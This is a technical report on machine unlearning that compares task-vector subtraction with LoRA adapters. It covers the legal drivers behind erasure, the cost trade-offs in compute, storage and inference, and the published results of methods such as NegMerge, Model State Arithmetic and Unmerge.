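# Unlearning by subtracting task vectors or adding adapters: compute saved at removal, and the costs in storage and inference

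## What the two methods are and which costs they shift

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen data's influence from a trained model, usually without retraining the model from the start. Two methods attempt this while avoiding most of the computing that full retraining would take. One subtracts a *task vector*, the change that learning the data causes in the model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training). The other attaches an *adapter*, a small extra module that the developer trains to suppress the data. Afterwards, the developer may have to store extra weights, run an extra module, or accept a somewhat worse model. The practical question is whether the saved computing still outweighs these drawbacks as deletion requests accumulate.

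### Why data has to come out of a model

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) described it as one of the most frequently exercised rights in the regulation. Guidance from the French data protection authority, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), applies the right to the model as well as the dataset if someone could extract personal data from the model, which is generally the case for large language models trained on public sources. Some of the demand also comes from copyright disputes. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, cite the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training.

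Deleting a document from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain why developers cannot simply undo the document's effect. Each training update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so an early document affects every later update. The order of the data is also partly random, and there is no efficient way to measure how far one document moved the weights. Unless the developer saved a copy of the model from just before the document first appeared, the convincing remedy is to retrain from scratch without it.

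Retraining without the data to be erased works well for a small model. In *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, a report commissioned by the EDPB, Shrishak (2025) treats retraining as the method that properly implements the right to erasure, but notes that it is expensive for large models, above all when many requests come in, and that the developer must have kept the training data. According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), even partial retraining is prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs behind its released models. Retraining would repeat only a final run, not the experiments that led up to it, which took most of that year's $5 billion in research compute.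 Even so, no developer is going to repeat a final run for every erasure request.

CNIL allows developers to retrain periodically and settle several requests at once, but the GDPR gives them only one month to comply, with a possible extension of two months. In the meantime, they can filter the model's outputs. Developers may also refuse a request if retraining would cost too much. In CNIL's example, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model, and the developer may in principle refuse because of the cost. Such refusals are justified only under the current state of the art, so a cheap and effective removal method would require developers to carry out more removals.

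### What counts as removal

Call the training data $D$. The *forget set* $F$ is the part whose influence has to go, and the *retain set* $R = D \setminus F$ is everything else, whose effect on the model should stay. A *deletion request* is one demand to remove one forget set. Because training involves chance, training on $R$ many times would give many slightly different models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define *exact unlearning* as a procedure whose results have the same distribution as those retrained models:

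$$\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)) = \mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Train}(R))$$

Here $\Theta_D$ is the model trained on all the data and $\mathcal{L}$ stands for "the distribution of". The relaxed version asks only that the two distributions lie within some tolerance of each other. One popular way to state the tolerance comes from differential privacy, a theory that bounds how much any single record can affect a result. It requires, for every set $S$ of possible models,

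$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, removal is exact.

Most people use *approximate unlearning* more loosely, for any removal meant to make the model behave as if it had never seen the forget set, whether or not anyone has proved a bound. This report does the same from here on. Yoon and colleagues object to this looser usage. They would keep the word "unlearning" for methods intended to match a retrained model, and call the rest suppression, editing or refusal.

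Their objection matters because a retrained model may still know much of what the forget set contains. If fifty documents give a scientist's birthplace and one of them has to go, a model trained on the other forty-nine will probably still name the town. A model that fails every question about the forget set may therefore have lost too much. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) describe the goal as removing only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. In some cases, this should change the model's answer. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "chair", only a model trained on that photograph would call the cat a chair, so a correct removal should correct the error. Triantafillou and colleagues, who trace the term "unlearning" to Cao and Yang in 2015, would call removing the effects of training on the forget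 set "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour given a few examples of it.

### Two ways to edit the weights

Most of a neural network's weights sit in matrices. A layer receives a list of numbers $x$ and multiplies it by its matrix $W$. *Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset, which shifts the weights a little. Write $\theta$ for all the weights of a model together. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the task vector as the difference that fine-tuning makes:

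$$\tau = \theta_{\text{finetuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

They then edited models by setting $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$, where $\lambda$ is the *scaling coefficient*. A positive $\lambda$ adds the ability and a negative one removes it. They first tried removal on image classifiers and on toxic text. To answer a deletion request, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, subtracts the old weights from the new ones to get $\tau$, and moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The developer chooses how far to move them by testing on held-out data.

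The vector measures how further training on the forget set changes the finished model's weights. This change isn't guaranteed to match the forget set's effect during the original training, so subtraction is generally approximate. The one exception is when the data entered the model only through a separate fine-tuning run, that run came last, and the developer kept the weight change $\tau$ it produced. Subtracting $\tau$ at full strength then restores the earlier weights exactly.

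An adapter leaves $W$ as it is and adds a correction beside it. In LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, build the correction from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The inner dimension $r$, called the *rank*, is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect before training. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the product $BA$ by $\alpha/r$, which sets the strength of the correction much as $\lambda$ does for a task vector. $W$ has $dk$ parameters, while the adapter has $r(d+k)$. For a square matrix 12,288 wide, the width that GPT-3 uses, $W$ has about 151 million parameters and a rank-4 adapter has about 98,000.

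People mostly use LoRA to teach a model something, but a developer can also use it for removal by training the adapter to change the model's outputs on the forget set and keep them the same on the retain set. Chen and Yang (2023), in *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, did this with "unlearning layers", training one for each deletion request. Their layers sit after a block of the network, whereas a LoRA adapter runs alongside a single matrix, but both methods train a small added part and keep the original weights fixed.

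A two-by-two example shows how closely the two methods are related. Let one matrix of the model be, before and after fine-tuning on the forget set,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{finetuned}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.2 & 1.4 \\ 0.1 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The task vector for this matrix is the difference, and in this (conveniently chosen) case it is also a LoRA product of rank 1:

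$$\tau = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = BA$$

Subtracting it at full strength, with $\lambda = -1$, gives

$$W - \tau = \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & 0.6 \\ -0.1 & 2.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

After the edit, the input $(1, 1)$ produces $(2.4, 2.7)$ instead of $(3, 3)$. The input $(2, -1)$ still produces $(3, -3)$, because $\tau$ maps it to zero. A low-rank edit doesn't change the output for inputs at right angles to every row of $A$, but it can change the output for any other input, including those unrelated to the forget set. How much retained ability survives depends on how many of the retained inputs are, like $(2, -1)$, at right angles to those rows.

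The example also suggests a hybrid. A developer can train a LoRA adapter to learn the forget set and then subtract $BA$, which amounts to a task vector in compact form. The two methods differ in training. A task vector comes from learning the data and reversing the change, while a suppressing adapter is trained directly against the data. Ren and colleagues accordingly classify the methods by aim, placing task arithmetic among those intended to remove knowledge and add-on modules among those intended to suppress it. This classification doesn't establish what either edit achieves.

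### Merging, stacking and routing

Once the edit exists, the developer can *merge* it, which means computing $W + BA$ (or $\theta + \lambda\tau$) once and serving the result as an ordinary model. Hu and colleagues note that each query then takes as much compute as before, since the merged matrix is the same size as the original. Developers usually merge task vectors.

*Stacking* keeps the adapters as separate modules that all run on top of the base model. With two of them, a layer computes

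$$h = Wx + B_1A_1x + B_2A_2x$$

Stacking LoRA adapters gives the same output as merging them, apart from rounding, so the choice between the two depends on computation and convenience. Stacking requires extra computation on every query, but it lets the developer withdraw or replace one adapter without touching the rest. Chen and Yang instead fuse their unlearning layers into a single layer, which stays separate from the base model. The fusion needs no further training, but for each forget set the developer must store a matrix of inner products of the model's internal representations of that data. The developer can delete the data itself but must keep this matrix, which may matter to someone who asked for their data to be erased.

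*Routing* keeps the adapters in an *adapter bank* and chooses which of them, if any, to apply to each input. Hu and colleagues mentioned choosing modules for each input where speed is not critical, and *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system for serving thousands of adapters concurrently. The advantage for unlearning is that a question about cooking need not pass through an adapter that suppresses somebody's medical records. But if the router fails to recognise a question about those records, the original model answers it.

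With stacking and routing, the base weights still contain whatever they learned from the forget set. By the reasoning that Yoon and colleagues apply to output filters and other run-time controls, this does not count as removal. Merging does change the weights, but anyone who holds both the merged weights and the adapter can subtract $BA$ to recover the originals. A stored task vector can be used to reverse an edit in the same way.

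### Who pays, and when

Five kinds of cost recur with every method.

| Cost entry | What it covers | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Records of where data came from, saved copies of the weights, training arranged to make removal easier | The developer | Before any request, even if none ever comes |
| Compute per removal | Fine-tuning for the task vector or training the adapter, then tuning its strength | The developer | At each request or batch of requests |
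| Storage | Base weights, task vectors, adapters, any data kept for later removals | Whoever keeps the files | For as long as the model or a later removal needs them |
| Extra compute per query | Running unmerged adapters and the router | Whoever runs the model; users may wait longer | At every query |
| Lost quality | Worse answers on matters outside the forget set | Users, including those who asked for nothing | From each removal onwards |

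Full retraining uses nearly all of its compute at removal. A merged task vector needs less compute at removal and adds none per query, so its main risk is lost quality. Stacked and routed adapters leave the base weights intact and also reduce compute at removal, but they need more storage and more compute per query. Before either method existed, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a similar trade-off, training a model in separate parts and saving snapshots along the way, which shortens retraining but takes more storage.

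The costs often fall on different organisations. CNIL expects a provider that retrains its model to supply the updated version to its users, if necessary under a contract that forbids them to keep using the old one. If the same applies after an edit that takes less compute, a provider that merges the edit into the model has to send out a full set of weights each time. An adapter is a much smaller file, but every firm that runs the model then has to attach it and pay for running it. Shrishak warns that deletions also reduce quality more for minority classes in the data, and recommends checking accuracy for each subgroup afterwards.

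The compute saved at removal is a fixed amount, while an unmerged adapter uses extra compute on every query. A removal yields a net saving only while that fixed amount exceeds everything since used for storage, queries and repairs to quality. The same adapter can therefore be worthwhile on a model that answers a thousand questions a day but not on one that answers a billion.

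## Making a task vector and subtracting it

The compute a task vector saves depends on how many attempts the developer needs to get a good one. The subtraction takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, which is negligible. Fine-tuning a copy of the model takes more, and searching for settings that work can take many times as much compute as a single fine-tuning run.

### From a deletion request to an edited model

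To remove a forget set $F$ from a model with weights $\theta$, the developer makes the task vector $\tau$ by fine-tuning a copy on $F$ with the ordinary training loss. The developer then builds an edited model for each of several scaling coefficients, measures on held-out examples how much each model has forgotten and how much ability it has kept, and deploys the best one.

The scaling coefficient $\lambda$ is negative for a removal, so it is easier to write $s = -\lambda$ for the strength of the subtraction:

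$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - s\tau$$

At $s = 1$ the weights move as far backwards as fine-tuning moved them forwards.

The developer first trains the copy on the forget set with ordinary fine-tuning because its loss levels off by itself, and the developer can then try subtracting the task vector at any strength without further training. A more direct method, *gradient ascent*, trains the model to do worse on the forget set, but its loss can keep rising long after the model has lost the data, and other abilities can collapse too.

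The vector must come from a model with the same architecture, since every entry of $\tau$ has to match a weight in $\theta$. Ilharco and colleagues also used only models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights. They advise care with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When they added two task vectors, raising the learning rate hurt the combined model sooner than the individual fine-tuned models, so a fine-tuned model can perform well on its own and still yield a poor vector.

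A larger $s$ usually forgets more and damages more, so the developer needs a rule for choosing it. *NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2025) follows the rule from the original task-vector work that the edited model must keep at least 95% of its original accuracy on a general validation set. For removing whole classes of images, *UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) tested the rule of taking the smallest strength that brings accuracy on the forget set down to 1% or less. This rule needs one forward pass over the forget set for each candidate strength. For the method being tested, it picked the best strength on the grid in five of six cases and came very close in the sixth, but it sometimes overshot badly in the hardest setting tested.

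Both rules assume that the developer wants accuracy on the forget set to be as low as possible. That is reasonable when removing a whole class, but not when removing individual records. In Kim and colleagues' comparison figures, an image classifier retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, still classified 94.8% of the removed images correctly. Its accuracy was about the same on images that no model had trained on. The right target accuracy for a deletion can therefore be almost any number, and the developer can't find it without retraining.

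Researchers often avoid this problem by using a retrained model to choose their settings. Tang and colleagues chose their main configurations this way, as did Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) in *Model State Arithmetic for Machine Unlearning*. This is fine for comparing methods on a small benchmark, but a developer who had a retrained model would serve it instead. The published scores therefore show what a method can reach with a coefficient that the developer may be unable to find.

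### What the search costs

When Kim and colleagues varied the fine-tuning settings, accuracy on the forget set differed by up to 15 percentage points. The settings that best preserved general ability also tended to forget the least. Finding a good vector therefore requires fine-tuning several copies of the model and searching over coefficients for each one.

Let $n$ be the number of copies, $E$ the number of passes over the forget set per copy, $m$ the number of coefficients tried for each copy, and $V$ the number of held-out examples in each trial. Training on an example takes roughly three times the compute of a forward pass, so the total, measured in forward passes, is about

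$$C \approx 3nE|F| + nmV$$

The compute quoted for one removal usually covers a single copy with the coefficient already chosen, so it is only $3E|F|$. Kim and colleagues say that 10 to 30 copies and 20 coefficients are typical, so choosing which model to serve takes 200 to 600 rounds of testing.

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, they fine-tuned 27 copies for 40, 50 or 60 passes each over a forget set of 5,000 images, which comes to 6.75 million image passes. Retraining from scratch on the other 45,000 images would reach that total after 150 passes. Tang and colleagues trained a larger network from scratch on a dataset of the same size in 100 passes. Fine-tuning one copy takes, on average, as much compute as fewer than six passes of retraining, so searching over 27 copies eliminates a large saving.

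That forget set was a tenth of the training data, far more than most requests would cover. Suppose instead that the developer of a large language model receives a request covering a million tokens (word fragments) and fine-tunes 30 copies for ten passes each. That is 300 million tokens of training, or 0.003% of a ten-trillion-token pre-training run, so even with the search, the method takes far less compute than full retraining.

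When the forget set is very small, however, the second term of the formula accounts for most of the compute. Ten fine-tuning passes over 40 question-and-answer pairs take the equivalent of 1,200 forward passes. Testing 20 coefficients on 1,000 held-out questions takes 20,000, and more if the model has to write out its answers. A developer can therefore save more compute by reducing the testing than by reducing the fine-tuning.

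Developers can reduce the compute needed to make a task vector by stopping fine-tuning early. Ilharco and colleagues found that a task vector approaches its final direction quickly, and that the accuracy gained by adding two such vectors levelled off after a few hundred steps. They showed this for adding abilities, so developers would have to check that it also holds for removing them.

The other is to reuse settings from an earlier request. Tang and colleagues tuned plain subtraction on one group of image classes (trees) and reused the settings on two other groups, searching again only over five strengths. Accuracy on the retain set was 96.9% after removing trees, 98.0% after removing aquatic mammals, and 90.4% after removing vehicles. Some of that spread may come from the classes themselves, but reused settings don't give consistent results.

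### The original experiments

Ilharco and colleagues first tried removal on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text and can classify pictures without special training. They made task vectors from eight datasets, including car models, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs, and subtracted each one separately. Their control task was ImageNet, a broad collection of everyday photographs. For text, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting task vector. They then used an automatic classifier to score 1,000 outputs for toxicity, and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (how poorly it predicts the next word, so lower is better).

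| Edit | CLIP ViT-L/14: accuracy on the eight tasks | CLIP ViT-L/14: ImageNet accuracy | GPT-2 Large: toxic outputs | GPT-2 Large: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Subtract task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The first control, gradient ascent, removed more of the target abilities than subtraction did, but it wrecked both models. The second, a random vector with each layer matched in size to the task vector, left those abilities almost intact, so the edit's direction matters as well as its size. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on non-toxic comments, a more ordinary alternative, cut toxic outputs to 1.8% with a perplexity of 17.2, both worse than with subtraction.

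The small loss on ImageNet usually gets too much credit, because a developer who rejects every coefficient that lowers general accuracy by more than 5% will end up with a model that has lost little of it. The experiment did show how far the target accuracy fell within that limit.

These experiments suppressed skills rather than deleting records. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on a public dataset, of cars for example, and then tested the edited model on other pictures of cars. They didn't try to erase the influence of particular images from CLIP's original training. Similarly, the toxic comments served as examples of a behaviour, not as documents to be removed from GPT-2. The experiments also didn't include a version of CLIP trained without the relevant images, which a claim of deletion would need for comparison.

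Suppressing the skill is enough for a company that wants its model to stop producing abuse. But someone who asks for their records to be erased wants only the effect of those records removed, not everything the model learned about the same task from other people's records.

### Why subtraction removes too much

Fine-tuning a copy of the model on a forget set teaches it more than the facts in that set. If the set contains questions and answers about one author, the copy learns the author's birthplace, but it may also get better at answering questions about authors in general, in the expected format and at the expected length. The task vector $\tau$ includes all of these changes, so subtracting it reverses them all.

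A first-order approximation makes the problem precise. Let $L_R$ be the model's loss on the retain set and $g_R$ its gradient, which gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest. For a small edit,

$$L_R(\theta - s\tau) \approx L_R(\theta) - s\, g_R \cdot \tau$$

If learning the forget set also helped with the retain set, moving along $\tau$ lowers $L_R$, so $g_R \cdot \tau$ is negative. The last term is then positive, and subtracting the vector raises the loss on the retain set.

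Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in a language model trained on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a vector for removing 1% of the authors and examined the 30 weights that subtraction would increase the most. For most of these weights, the change was in the direction that raises the loss on the authors meant to be kept. The sample is tiny, though it covers the largest increases. Lowering $s$ reduces the damage but also weakens the forgetting. Cai and colleagues also found that the relation between the vector and the retain gradient varies from weight to weight, so no single coefficient suits them all.

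Task vectors overlap more when their data is similar. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to right angles with each other, but less so for related tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. This is a problem for deletion requests because one customer's file looks very much like another's, so the retained data that most resembles the forget set may belong to customers who didn't request deletion.

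A test on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, shows how much the shared part can matter. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, fine-tuned the model on toxic text and then split the task vector in two. To do so they collected seven other fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B from a public repository, including ones trained on physics, Roman history and general instructions. In each weight matrix they looked for directions that the toxic vector and the other vectors had in common. If $P_i$ is the projection onto the column space of vector $i$ (all the output directions which that vector can produce), a shared direction $z$ passes through every projection unchanged:

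$$P_1P_2\cdots P_k\, z = z$$

Real vectors never line up perfectly, so Damirchi and colleagues counted a direction as shared if the chain of projections multiplied it by a factor (its eigenvalue) above 0.85. They removed the shared directions from the toxic vector and subtracted only what was left.

| Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Average on four control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
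| No edit | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Subtract the whole vector | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Subtract only the unique part | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |

On ToxiGen, a benchmark of subtle hate speech, subtracting the whole vector barely reduced toxicity and lowered the score on the control tasks by 4.4 points. The control tasks cover mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and questions in several languages. Subtracting only the unique part reduced toxicity much more and lowered the control score by less than two points. With the whole vector, the mathematics score didn't fall, but the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks dropped from 39.0 to 30.1.

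The split requires finding or training other models, and "shared" means only shared with those models. An ability that none of them exercised would get no protection. When Damirchi and colleagues used fewer models to isolate the toxic part, control scores fell faster as they increased the strength. Like the earlier GPT-2 experiment, their experiment removed a behaviour, not a set of documents.

### What theory can promise

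Subtraction is certain to work when it reverses a separate, final training run and the developer saved that run's weight change. In other cases, the available mathematical results mostly put bounds on the damage to performance on retained data, one layer at a time.

Let $x$ be the input that a layer receives when the model processes a retained example, and let $\Sigma_R$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the retain set. Subtracting $s\tau$ from the layer's matrix changes its output by $-s\tau x$. The average squared size of that change is exactly

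$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\,\|s\tau x\|^2 = s^2\, \mathrm{tr}(\tau\, \Sigma_R\, \tau^\top)$$

Doubling the strength quadruples that average.

Tang and colleagues turn this into a bound that a developer can act on. Take the $k$ directions in which retained inputs are largest, and let $P_R$ be the projection onto them. Let $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ be the average squared sizes of the inputs along successive directions. Then

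$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\,\|s\tau x\|^2 \le s^2\left(\mu_1 \|\tau P_R\|^2 + \mu_{k+1}\|\tau\|^2\right)$$

The first term is small if the vector avoids the main retained directions, and the second is small if the vector itself is small. They also prove a matching bound on how strongly what remains of the fine-tuning after the edit still responds to the forget set's inputs.

Neither bound proves removal. Both treat each layer separately and don't account for how an edit in an early layer changes the inputs to later layers. More importantly, they don't measure the distance to a retrained model. As Tang and colleagues point out, a retrained model would still respond to whatever the forget set has in common with everything else, so a perfect score on the forgetting bound could be a mistake.

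Part of the difficulty is that a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so reversing a step doesn't simply reverse its effect. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard instead fine-tune a linear approximation of the network, whose output does change in proportion to its weights. Kim and colleagues tried this on the smallest of three CLIP models. Subtraction then lowered average accuracy on the eight target tasks to 8.9%, compared with 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, at about the same ImageNet accuracy. This is a bigger improvement than most of the remedies below achieve on the same test. Linear fine-tuning also takes more computing, and they didn't have enough computing power to run it on the largest CLIP model.

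### Cleaning the vector before subtracting it

NegMerge, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, makes use of the copies that a search would otherwise throw away. The idea is that a change which the forget set really requires should appear whatever the fine-tuning settings were, while a change that depends on the settings is probably noise. So the method compares the task vectors of all $n$ copies, weight by weight. If every copy moved a weight in the same direction, the method keeps the average change, and if even one copy disagrees, it sets the change to zero:

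$$\tau_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i \odot \mathbf{1}_{\text{all signs agree}}$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. If three copies change a weight by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the merged vector contains 0.2 for that weight, but if the changes are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, it contains zero. With 30 copies, only 5 to 10% of the model's weights change.

On the three CLIP models, NegMerge lowered average accuracy on the target tasks to 20.8%, 19.2% and 17.3%. The best single vector from the same pool lowered it to 23.6%, 20.6% and 19.2%, with similar ImageNet accuracy. The gain is consistent but modest, and simple averaging of the copies achieved some of it. Another experiment supports the reasoning about signs. On the car dataset, subtracting only the changes that had the same sign in every copy left 27.4% accuracy, while subtracting only those whose signs differed left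 40.2%.

Results are less encouraging for deleting individual records. On the random tenth of CIFAR-10, NegMerge came closer to the retrained model than the best single vector did, with an average gap of 1.07 points across four measures, against 1.62. This good result did not carry over to Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, where the gaps were nearly the same, at 17.46 for NegMerge and 17.54 for the best single vector. There, NegMerge seriously damaged the model's accuracy on the retain set, which was 76.0%, compared with 100.0% for the retrained model.

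NegMerge saves compute for a developer who would have fine-tuned 30 copies anyway, because it cuts the coefficient search from 600 trials to 20. Merging 30 copies of the smallest CLIP model takes 37 seconds. But if the developer would otherwise have fine-tuned only one copy, NegMerge multiplies the fine-tuning by the number of copies. Ten copies seem to be enough, since on the car dataset they left 26.6% accuracy, slightly better than 30 copies did. Three are probably too few, since when Tang and colleagues ran NegMerge with three copies, it took nearly three times as long as plain subtraction and scored almost the same.

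Cai and colleagues clean a single vector instead. They multiply each entry by a weight between zero and one, which depends on how much that parameter matters to the forget set compared with the retain set. They estimate this from the gradients $g_F$ and $g_R$ of the two losses:

$$w_i = \frac{|g_{F,i}|}{|g_{F,i}| + |g_{R,i}|}$$

A small constant in the formula prevents division by zero. A parameter keeps 75% of its change if its gradient is three times as large on the forget set as on the retain set, and 25% if the reverse is true. A second version separates the parameters more sharply by squaring the gradients first, which changes these figures to 90% and 10%.

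Cai and colleagues tested both versions on TOFU and on MUSE, a test suite built from news articles and books. They report that using the weights worked consistently better than plain subtraction and, in many cases, better than widely used methods that train the model to forget. They made their vector by fine-tuning the original model, before it had learned any of the test data.

The extra work is one gradient computation on the forget set and one on the retain set. The paper describes this overhead as minimal, and on TOFU it is, because the retain set has fewer than 4,000 questions. But computing a gradient over a whole dataset takes about as much compute as one pass of training on it. If the retain set is nearly all of a large language model's pre-training data, one pass takes roughly as much compute as pre-training did. In practice, the developer therefore has to use a sample, and the weights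 protect only the abilities that the sample exercises.

### Taking the vector from an earlier checkpoint

All the methods so far require choosing a starting point for fine-tuning. The finished model's loss on the forget set may already be close to zero, which would leave it little to learn, even though it is the obvious starting point.

Model State Arithmetic, from Rezaei and colleagues, starts from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, from before the model met the forget set. Developers often keep such copies in case a training run crashes. The method fine-tunes the checkpoint on the forget set, takes the difference $\tau_F$ and subtracts it from the finished model. If the developer has retained data to hand, the method also fine-tunes the checkpoint on a sample of it, equal in size to the forget set, and adds back the resulting vector $\tau_R$:

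$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - s\,\tau_F + b\,\tau_R$$

The second vector is meant to restore whatever the first one took away by accident.

Rezaei and colleagues removed two of TOFU's 200 authors from a model and asked it the 40 questions about them. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was closest to the true answer, the answer from a model never trained on those authors, or one of several wrong answers.

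| Where the vector came from | No longer gives the true answer | Matches the model that never saw the authors | Keeps its answers on other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Checkpoint after instruction training | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Checkpoint before instruction training | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Model that never saw the authors | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The edited model stopped giving the true answer to nine more questions with the earliest checkpoint than with the finished model, and it kept its other knowledge equally well. RMU, which trains the model to forget by scrambling its internal representations, scored 0.70, 0.30 and 0.86, so the earliest checkpoint also beat a strong competitor on both measures of forgetting. Still, with that checkpoint, the edited model's answers matched the target model's on fewer than half the questions. Each question moves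 these scores by 0.025, so small differences in the table mean little.

The setting was also favourable, because the model was trained on the invented authors in a short final run, and both checkpoints date from just before it. A document from the middle of pre-training is harder to remove, because the model's weights have changed a lot since then. Rezaei and colleagues found that closer checkpoints work better, but even one a trillion tokens away from the forget set can be useful.

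The extra compute at removal is small if the developer already has a suitable checkpoint. Adding $\tau_R$ roughly doubles the fine-tuning and adds a second coefficient. Twenty values of each make 400 combinations, and testing them all could easily take more compute than making both vectors. Rezaei and colleagues found that without $\tau_R$ the model forgot about as well and retained nearly as much, so the simpler version is a sensible place to start.

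### Solving for the part to remove

Unmerge, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, starts from the total change that fine-tuning made to the model, $\tau_m$, which mixes the effects of the forget set and the retain set. It tries to isolate the forget set's part of that change separately in each layer, without further fine-tuning on the forget set.

First, the developer runs the forget set and the retain set through the model once and records the inputs that each layer receives. From these the method extracts a small number of main directions for each set, with projections $P_F$ and $P_R$. It then looks for the forget component $\tau_F$ that makes the following sum small:

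$$\|(\tau_m - \tau_F)P_F\|^2 + \rho\,\|\tau_F P_R\|^2 + \gamma\,\|\tau_F\|^2$$

The first term is large if the remaining weight change still responds to forget inputs. The second is large if the edit would change how the layer responds to retained inputs, and the third is large if the edit itself is large. The developer chooses $\rho$ and $\gamma$, which set how much the second and third terms count. Finally, the developer subtracts $s\tau_F$ from the layer's weights. Like a LoRA adapter, $\tau_F$ is the product of two thin matrices, so it has low rank.

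The exact solution shows how the method handles overlap. Each forget direction keeps a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1 + \gamma + \rho\sigma^2}$$

of its original change, where $\sigma$ runs from 0 for a direction that retained inputs never use to 1 for a direction they fully share. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 5$, a direction private to the forget set keeps 67% of its change and a fully shared one keeps 15%. The edit therefore concentrates on what is specific to the forget set. (For images, Tang and colleagues run 100 steps of an optimiser and stop a little short of this solution, which worked more reliably.)

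They tested the method by removing groups of five related classes from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. For each result, they measured the gap in accuracy between the edited and retrained models on the forget set, the retain set and new test images. They then subtracted each gap from 1 and multiplied the three results to get a score, so a score of 1 means all three accuracies match. The figures below are averages over three groups, for a network that started from pre-trained weights. SalUn, a rival method, retrains selected weights on random labels.

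| Method | Forget set accuracy | Retain set accuracy | Test accuracy | Score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.0% | 100.0% | 80.5% | 1 | not given |
| Plain subtraction | 2.3% | 95.1% | 72.8% | 0.858 | 4 |
| NegMerge, three copies | 3.4% | 95.8% | 73.5% | 0.860 | 11 |
| SalUn | 6.1% | 99.9% | 80.5% | 0.937 | 112 |
| Unmerge, fastest version | 0.1% | 99.8% | 79.3% | 0.985 | 8 |

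Almost all of Unmerge's eight seconds went on the pass over the data and the extraction of directions, and the solve took less than one second. On Tiny ImageNet, the best version took 99 seconds and scored 0.990, while plain subtraction took 18 seconds and scored 0.789. None of these times include the search for settings. Unmerge's settings are the number of directions, the layers to leave alone, the two penalties and the strength. Tang and colleagues tuned them on one group of classes per dataset, and the other groups needed only small changes.

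Dropping the last two terms from the sum and retuning the strength lowered the fastest version's score on the tree classes from 0.987 to 0.480. Putting back only the term that protects retained inputs recovered nearly all of the loss. This is good evidence that shared directions are the main reason subtraction over-forgets, at least when the forget set is a group of classes. It is less clear that the repair needs task vectors. An older method by Kodge, Saha and Roy, which removes forget directions from the weights without a task vector, scored 0.962 in the same eight seconds, although it did much worse on Tiny ImageNet.

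Likewise, a pass over the retain set takes little compute only when the set is small. For a large language model, the developer would have to sample the retain set, as with the gradient weights, but could then save the retained directions and reuse them for later requests on the same model.

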